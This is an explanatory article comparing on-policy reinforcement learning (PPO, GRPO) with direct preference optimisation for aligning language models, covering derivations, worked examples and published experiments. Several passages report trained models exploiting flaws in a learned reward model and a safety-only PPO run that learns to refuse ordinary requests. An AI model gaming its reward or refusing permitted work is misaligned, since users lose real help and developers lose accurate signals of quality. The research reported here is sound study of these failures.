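# On-policy reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation for aligning language models: how they compare

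## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. When prompted for the US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009.

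Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Lambert divides it into three kinds of optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model to match people's judgements about which answers are better. The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer.

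Preference fine-tuning has two main forms. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of response pairs, without generating new ones. In theory both methods have the same goal, so any difference between their results in practice needs explaining.

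Reinforcement learning is the older method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and the agent was trained to maximise that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer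 could optimise the same mathematical objective without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. In both methods, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

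### From demonstrations to a reward

Both routes begin with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to give the demonstrated tokens high probability. The fine-tuned model is then usually the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy is the reference model that the policy should stay close to.

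People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so the next dataset consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

To get from comparisons to a number, both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

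P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the gap is 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either response. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who wins. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because the formula alone implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the formula's predictions, which matters a great deal for DPO.

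A reward model is a network that estimates r. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the output layer of a fine-tuned language model with one that produces a single number, then trained the model to minimise −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

### The shared objective

Training a policy only to maximise the reward model's score tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. A policy optimised strongly for that score will produce odd responses that score well but are bad. This is called reward over-optimisation, where the measured reward rises while true quality falls.

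The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it gives the objective that both methods share:

maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase reward.

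Ordinary differentiation can't maximise this objective, because the average is over sampled text and sampling a token is a discrete step. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that score well.

### One PPO update and one GRPO update

The standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

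1. Generate. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. A complete response or run of this kind is a rollout.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response a number, which counts as the reward of its last token. Every token also incurs a small charge, β times the log of its probability under the policy divided by that under the reference model. These charges carry the KL penalty.
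3. Compute advantages. A second trained network, the value network, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went after it than the value network had predicted.
4. Clip. Let ρ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the response was sampled. With advantage A, the quantity to maximise is min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ), where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits.
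5. Update. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy by the clipped quantity and the value network by its prediction error. Then the trainer throws the batch away and generates a new one.

To illustrate step 4, suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability only up to 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. The objective takes the minimum so that when an update has lowered a good token's probability, the full incentive to raise it again remains. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robots, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The same algorithm with no clip and no penalty scored −0.39, worse than no training. Those policies were tiny networks with two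 layers of 64 units, but a single oversized update poses the same danger to a large model.

PPO therefore uses four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the frozen reference model. Only the first two are trained during PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

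Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: the value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a response carries a score. GRPO gets its baseline from other samples instead. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the advantage of response i is

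A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a right step or a wrong one. If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt's rewards. GRPO then updates the model as PPO does, with the same clipped ratio, but the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward.

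That leaves three networks, or two when a check on the answer replaces the reward model. But GRPO needs many responses per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Training on about 144,000 questions raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so ρ was exactly 1 at each update and the clip had no effect.

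GRPO is one of several methods that do without a value network. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also lists RLOO, ReMax and REINFORCE++. *OR Else* (2026) treats the way of estimating the advantage and the form of the policy loss as separable, and replaces GRPO's clipped loss while keeping its group advantages. A known flaw in GRPO's original formula is that it divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short wrong one, which can make responses longer. Later versions often drop the division.

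### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out, and the objective for one prompt is the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and reweighting each response according to its reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

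Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π_opt into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt )

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π_opt.

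This formula was known before DPO and had seemed of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function is, in other words, a statement about how its optimal policy differs from the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model looks only at the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for people's preferences with no reward model and no partition function in it. Replace π_opt by the policy in training, ask for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable, and the DPO loss appears:

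loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log( π / π_ref ) in place of the reward r. This expression, called the implicit reward, increases as the policy makes a response more likely relative to the reference model. Training uses two networks, the policy and the reference model, and does not require generating responses. Because the reference model is frozen and the preference pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once and store them.

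For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| exp(reward / β) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward / β) | 3.69 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
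| Optimal probability (divide by Z = 4.02) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Implicit reward | 0.30 | −0.70 | −1.70 |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.91 and a penalty of 0.22 for drifting from the reference, for a net of 0.70. Staying at the reference would net 0.30. Always giving response 1 would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.35, for a net of 0.65, so the penalty favours keeping some variety. The implicit rewards in the last row are each 0.70 lower than the true ones, which is β log Z. The gap between responses 1 and 2 is therefore 0.30 − (−0.70) = 1, the same as the gap between their true rewards.

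### What the DPO gradient does to each response

Each training step on the DPO loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The same weight scales both pushes: β times σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺). It is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so the σ factor is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.27 when the implicit reward of y⁺ exceeds that of y⁻ by 1. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

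In the example, training converges to the correct gap only if the labels are as mixed as Bradley-Terry predicts. With a true gap of 1, raters choose response 1 in 73% of comparisons and response 2 in 27%. At the optimum, the frequent small updates that widen the gap balance the rare large updates that narrow it. When a pair has only one label, as is often the case in real datasets, no updates narrow the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. A reward model fitted to a single label has the same problem.

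A less obvious problem is that the loss depends on the two responses only through the implicit gap, so it doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. In the three-response example, a policy could give the responses probabilities of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.73. The implicit gap between responses 1 and 2 would still be 1, and the loss on that pair would be the same as at the optimum, even though most of the probability has gone to response 3, the worst one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) builds a three-response counterexample on this difference between the two methods.

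The chosen response's probability can fall in real models too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and demonstrates it on unsafe prompts. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, but both became less likely, and compliance became more likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% after. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Developers monitoring the training loss would still have seen it fall as expected.

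### The loss and the source of the responses are separate choices

Choosing between PPO and DPO combines two decisions that people often treat as one. The first is which loss to use. It can be a policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by an advantage, or a pairwise loss such as DPO's. The second is where the responses come from and when they are generated.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the training step of every method in the same form, as the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient and averaged over some source of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses a coefficient of 1 on text that humans selected. DPO uses a positive coefficient for chosen responses and a negative one for rejected responses. PPO and GRPO use advantages as coefficients, on text that the policy has just produced.

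The source of the responses can vary by degrees. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it with a number s, the count of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. If s is infinite, the starting model writes all the responses before training begins, which is offline training. If s = 1, the current policy writes every batch, which is online training. Values in between give semi-online training, where a copy of the policy writes the responses and the trainer refreshes that copy every s updates.

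| | Offline | Semi-online | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient loss | Uncommon, since ρ drifts far from 1 | PPO with several updates per batch, mildly | PPO and GRPO as usually run |
| Pairwise loss | DPO as published in 2023 | Iterative DPO, with new pairs each round | Online DPO |

Online DPO needs new response pairs labelled during training, faster than people can label them. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the current model writes two responses and another language model picks the better one. Lanchantin and colleagues score a group of responses with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. For mathematics, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and skip the prompt if the answers are all correct or all incorrect. The loss is the same as in offline DPO. *Coverage Improvement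 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise defines on-policy DPO as the standard loss applied to batches from the current policy.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use "on-policy" only to describe where the responses came from, and note that "online" in classical reinforcement learning refers to whether data collection continues during training. In most experiments on language models, however, both words mean training on responses that the current policy has just generated.

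Offline training also varies in how closely the data match the policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates the response pairs, so the data match the policy at the first step and a mismatch grows only as the policy changes. With a downloaded public dataset, there is a mismatch from the start because another model generated the responses. This mismatch between the responses in the data and those the policy produces is called distribution shift. A related idea, coverage, is the extent to which the data include the kinds of response the policy may come to produce. In the three-response example, the dataset had poor coverage because no comparison involved response 3, and probability shifted to that response.

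*DeepSeekMath* offers early evidence that the source of the training answers matters even when the loss is the same. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. The offline run used answers from the frozen starting model, and the online run used answers from the current policy. The two performed similarly at first, but the online run later pulled clearly ahead. This fits the mechanism, since the policy is still close to the starting model early in training. GRPO in turn beat the online run, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to GRPO's graded positive and negative coefficients. This second comparison is less controlled, because GRPO also took its reward from a learned model, while the fine-tuning run used a rule.

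The 2023 DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, was the first to compare PPO and DPO directly, and it changed both the loss and the source of the training data at once. Its models had up to 6 billion parameters. In summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. When human raters compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. In writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

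That last result shows that the comparison settles little. Both methods aim at the same optimum, and a PPO run with the true reward has better information than DPO, so it can only have lost because it optimised poorly. The PPO side was weaker still in the dialogue experiment. The publicly available PPO model tested there did not beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for the DPO policy, at any prompt or sampling temperature tried, and the experiment used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO. The experiments established that DPO works and is easy to run, but not whether it would beat a well-tuned PPO.

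### Five points of comparison

A developer choosing between the methods cares about more than the final score, and five considerations recur in the experiments that followed.

The most visible difference is in compute. PPO holds up to four networks in memory and spends much of its time generating text, while offline DPO holds two and generates no text. The open training recipes from the research institute Ai2 give the difference in hours. Online DPO loses much of this advantage because it has to generate and score responses, as GRPO does.

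DPO lets a team change something, retrain and look at the result more quickly than reinforcement learning does. Trying a new value of β takes one more pass over the stored pairs with DPO, whereas reinforcement learning requires generating all the responses again. The advantage is smaller when the goal itself changes, because somebody then has to relabel the pairs.

Exploration matters most in multi-step tasks, where training has to judge a trajectory, the full sequence of the policy's actions and observations. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that offline methods are limited to behaviour that the initial model and the preference data already support well. Sampling from the current policy loosens that limit but does not remove it, because training cannot reinforce behaviour the policy never tries. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a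 majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right, which means the model had become more dependable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Data quality affects the two methods differently. Offline DPO learns only from the preference pairs, including their errors and gaps. In reinforcement learning with a learned reward, the pairs train a reward model, which can generalise beyond them but can also be wrong in ways that the policy then exploits. On-policy training alone does not prevent this, because the reward model's data may come from earlier models. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some came from PPO policies. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that collecting human comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

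The shared objective helps least with imposing hard safety constraints. Some methods add a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. They can then require average harm to stay below a limit, which is called an expected-cost constraint. A hard constraint is stricter because it requires every response to be safe, so unsafe responses must have probability zero. Under the formula for π_opt, no finite penalty can achieve this. The formula multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so any response the reference model could give keeps some probability. In the worked example, the worst response still comes up about 7 times in 1,000.

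## The Tsinghua comparison of PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

The 2023 experiments left open whether DPO would beat a well-tuned PPO. DPO still spread quickly, and by early 2024 it had produced many of the strongest results on academic benchmarks, while OpenAI and Anthropic had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, asked whether DPO was the better method or whether academic groups had been running PPO badly. They concluded that PPO performs better when run well, and that DPO does worse when its training pairs differ from what the model would generate.

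### The theorem and its counterexample

The theorem compares two sets of policies built from the same preference pairs. The PPO set contains every policy that is optimal for some reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. According to the theorem, the DPO set includes every policy in the PPO set, plus others.

The derivation of DPO implies that every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss. If a policy is optimal for a reward r, its implicit reward differs from r only by a term that cancels in the loss. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, and if one is as low as possible, so is the other. So DPO does not avoid the problem of a badly fitted reward model. Whenever PPO could exploit an error in the reward model, some minimiser of the DPO loss has the same fault.

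Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible responses to show that DPO has extra solutions. The dataset contains a single pair, in which response 1 beats response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is at its minimum whenever b is 0, however the remaining probability is distributed. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while putting a probability of 0.9 on a response absent from the data. PPO can't learn such a policy, because its optimal policy never produces a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

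The counterexample depends on that exact zero, which real language models don't produce because their output layer gives every token some probability. Suppose the reference model gave response 3 a probability of 0.001, and β were 0.1. The single pair doesn't constrain response 3's reward, so a reward model can fit the pair perfectly and still overrate response 3. If it scores response 3 just 0.84 above response 1, the optimal policy for that reward makes response 3 nine times as likely as response 1, as in the DPO row. When the reference model gives every response some probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs as well as any other. The two sets of policies are then identical, provided the reward model can represent any reward.

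PPO and DPO still differ in practice. PPO samples from the current policy, so if response 3 becomes likely, it appears in the batches and the KL penalty discourages it. The DPO loss has no term for response 3. In a toy test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model and DPO both overrated responses missing from the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept these responses rare.

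The theorem also concerns minimisers, and training may never reach most of them. In practice, the result depends on where gradient descent leads from the reference model. *Unintentional Unalignment* examines this with one prompt and responses of one token each. When DPO trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, while several forms of "Yes" became more likely. The output layer holds a vector for each token, and a DPO step pushes the model's internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and what is left may favour "Yes" more than "No". Gradient descent can thus move probability to responses outside the pair, in real networks and without any zeros. This supports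 the warning about DPO better than the counterexample does.

The comparison also depends on what the networks can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, reinforcement learning and DPO do equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy. If only the policy is too limited, reinforcement learning does at least as well and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. Experiments with online DPO on GPT-2 Large, a model of 774 million parameters, fitted both predictions. They also constructed a task where, with limited data, DPO needs many more preference pairs than a reward model does, because a reward model has to score only the finished response, while a DPO policy must in effect learn, at each token,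 how much reward is still to come.

### Dialogue and safety on Llama-2-7B

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 compared replies to 100 queries, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in five, but human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

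The safety experiment used data from the Safe RLHF project, whose own method enforces a limit on harm during reinforcement learning. Each entry has two responses to a question, with labels for which is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The Safe RLHF project's evaluation models then scored the trained policies. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model the project had released, so a positive number means the policy was more helpful.

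| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset) | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
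| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Plain DPO did badly partly because the starting model had been trained on Alpaca data, while the preference pairs came from a different source. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO reduced this distribution shift and raised the safety rate by 16 percentage points. The same extra step barely changed PPO's safety rate.

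DPO's results depended heavily on which preference pairs were filtered out. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO trains the model to favour a harmful one. Removing those pairs made DPO safer and raised its helpfulness above plain PPO's, but not above that of PPO started from the same fine-tuned model. Also removing the pairs of two safe responses made DPO safer still, but those were the only pairs whose label depended on helpfulness, and DPO's helpfulness fell by more than five points.

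PPO needed those pairs too. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues applied the filters to PPO's data. Without pairs of two unsafe responses, PPO's helpfulness rose to +5.88 and its safety rate fell to 92.6%. With both filters, its safety rate was 94.9% and its helpfulness −8.04, worse on both measures than DPO with the same filters. The reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing is always safe, so the policy often refused to answer. The main results compare PPO trained on the full data with DPO trained on the filtered data. Each method was therefore trained on the version of the data that made it safest, but the size of PPO's lead depends on that choice.

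Iterative DPO kept the same loss but changed where the responses came from. The fine-tuned model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and after each round the newest policy became the reference model. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Responses from the model itself were therefore enough to close the safety gap, but not the gap in helpfulness, which stayed near −3. Xu and colleagues do not explain why. The pairwise loss alone is an unlikely cause, since Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta later found that online DPO matches GRPO.

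### Programming problems

Code tests the optimisers more cleanly because test cases determine whether a program is correct, so PPO needs no learned reward model. Xu and colleagues used two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. PPO's reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The starting models were versions of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, fine-tuned on the task. The table shows the share of introductory APPS problems that each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

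| Code Llama size | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO did not improve the 7B model but did improve the larger ones, most clearly on hard problems. It raised the 34B model's score on competition-level problems from 3.9% to 9.1%.

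The results were most lopsided on CodeContests, where each model could generate 1,000 programs per problem, from which ten were submitted after running them on the public tests. The 34B starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, above the 16.4% solved by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. DPO solved none, and after one pass through the data its model was generating meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

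Shi and colleagues cite the results on safety and APPS as support for their prediction that reinforcement learning does better when its reward is accurate. The way DPO's training pairs were made is another possible explanation. In the code experiments, PPO trained only on the model's own programs, while DPO's pairs included programs from the dataset. On CodeContests, both the correct and incorrect programs came from the dataset. On APPS, the model wrote five programs for each problem, and when all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the chosen response. Even the 34B starting model solved only about 10% of the middle tier of APPS test problems in five attempts, so many chosen programs probably came from the dataset, while every rejected one came from the model. DPO can lower its loss on such pairs by learning to distinguish the dataset's style from the model's, without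 learning what makes a program correct.

A further test on APPS fits this account. DPO solved 0.24% of problems on average when it started from the 13B Code Llama without fine-tuning on the task, which was further from the dataset's programs. It solved 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned version. The same change raised PPO's result only from 13.8% to 15.1%.

The CodeContests score of zero still looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but report a single learning rate. They found that changing β on APPS made little difference. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, give a reason to search more widely. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on the filtered safety pairs with many combinations of learning rate, β and number of passes. DPO's performance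 dropped sharply from its best setting to its 75th-percentile setting, and many runs did not improve on the starting model.

### PPO with a small batch

PPO also failed on code at first. With 64 responses per batch, it lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then added three changes one at a time, and with all three, PPO raised the score above its starting point.

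| | APPS introductory | APPS competition | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batch | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update depends less on which responses are in the batch. It recovered almost all of the lost performance on introductory problems. A larger batch, 512 responses by default, makes each update less noisy. If one program in ten is correct, a batch of 64 contains about six correct programs and a batch of 512 contains about fifty.

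With a moving reference model, the trainer gradually shifts the reference model's weights towards the policy's during training. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its recent versions but lets it move further from its starting point. This helped most on the middle tier of APPS problems, where the score rose from 14.6% to 18.0%. Because the reference model moved, the best PPO runs did not optimise the shared objective that the theorem assumes, in which the reference model is frozen.

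For dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012, and PPO with the small batch was already well ahead of DPO. On code, however, untuned PPO halved the model's score, and a team that tried it might reasonably have given up. PPO also varies more from run to run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares how training changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B under three random seeds. The cosine similarity between seeds, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction, was at least 0.998 for DPO and between 0.87 and 0.93 for PPO.

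### Later head-to-head comparisons

Later studies mostly find smaller gaps. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five datasets. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across their benchmarks. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO also led on code and safety in the Tsinghua results, but by much more.

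On safety, a more recent study slightly favours DPO. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the EACL 2026 student workshop, compared PPO and DPO with two newer relatives of DPO, starting from LLaMA-7B. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the responses, and human annotators agreed with it on safety 98.4% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, first on prompts like those in training and then on two unfamiliar sets.

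| | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

All four methods improved on the starting model, but only PPO and DPO performed well on unfamiliar prompts. DPO's good performance is consistent with the Tsinghua filter results, because Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They also included ordinary instruction-following pairs, which may be why PPO did not refuse everything. They still had to keep PPO's KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that.

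PPO was usually more helpful than DPO in the Tsinghua experiments, but Janiak and colleagues found DPO more factual on unfamiliar instructions and better at offering a safe alternative when it refused, though much wordier. On one unfamiliar set of ordinary instructions, the judge rated 26% of DPO's answers at least as concise as the reference answer, compared with 56% of PPO's. The two methods can therefore rank differently on a helpfulness score than on separate criteria. Janiak and colleagues tested one small, old model, and the only PPO setting they tuned was the KL penalty.

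Comparisons with GRPO, which has largely replaced PPO in work on reasoning, are just as mixed. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K using a shared codebase. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead. Two other GRPO variants did worse than DPO at both sizes, and one of them collapsed to 5.2% at the larger size, so online training was again easy to get wrong. The differences also did not carry over to the harder problems in MATH, where the best and worst of five methods were 0.54 points apart. Li ran no online reinforcement learning on the 3B and 7B models, so the ranking at those sizes is unknown.

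DPO has outperformed on-policy reinforcement learning in some comparisons. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO for training a language model that writes plans for a separate agent. The agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with DPO's plans and 18% with GRPO's. The difference is small, but the paper's explanation is plausible: the planner only had to rank alternative plans for the same instruction, which is what a pairwise loss trains it to do.

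The theoretical survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains the conflicting results by how well the preference data cover the possible responses. It recommends DPO when the preference data are good and varied, and PPO when they are limited and the model has to explore beyond them. This fits the Tsinghua results, where DPO did worst on pairs least like the model's own writing.

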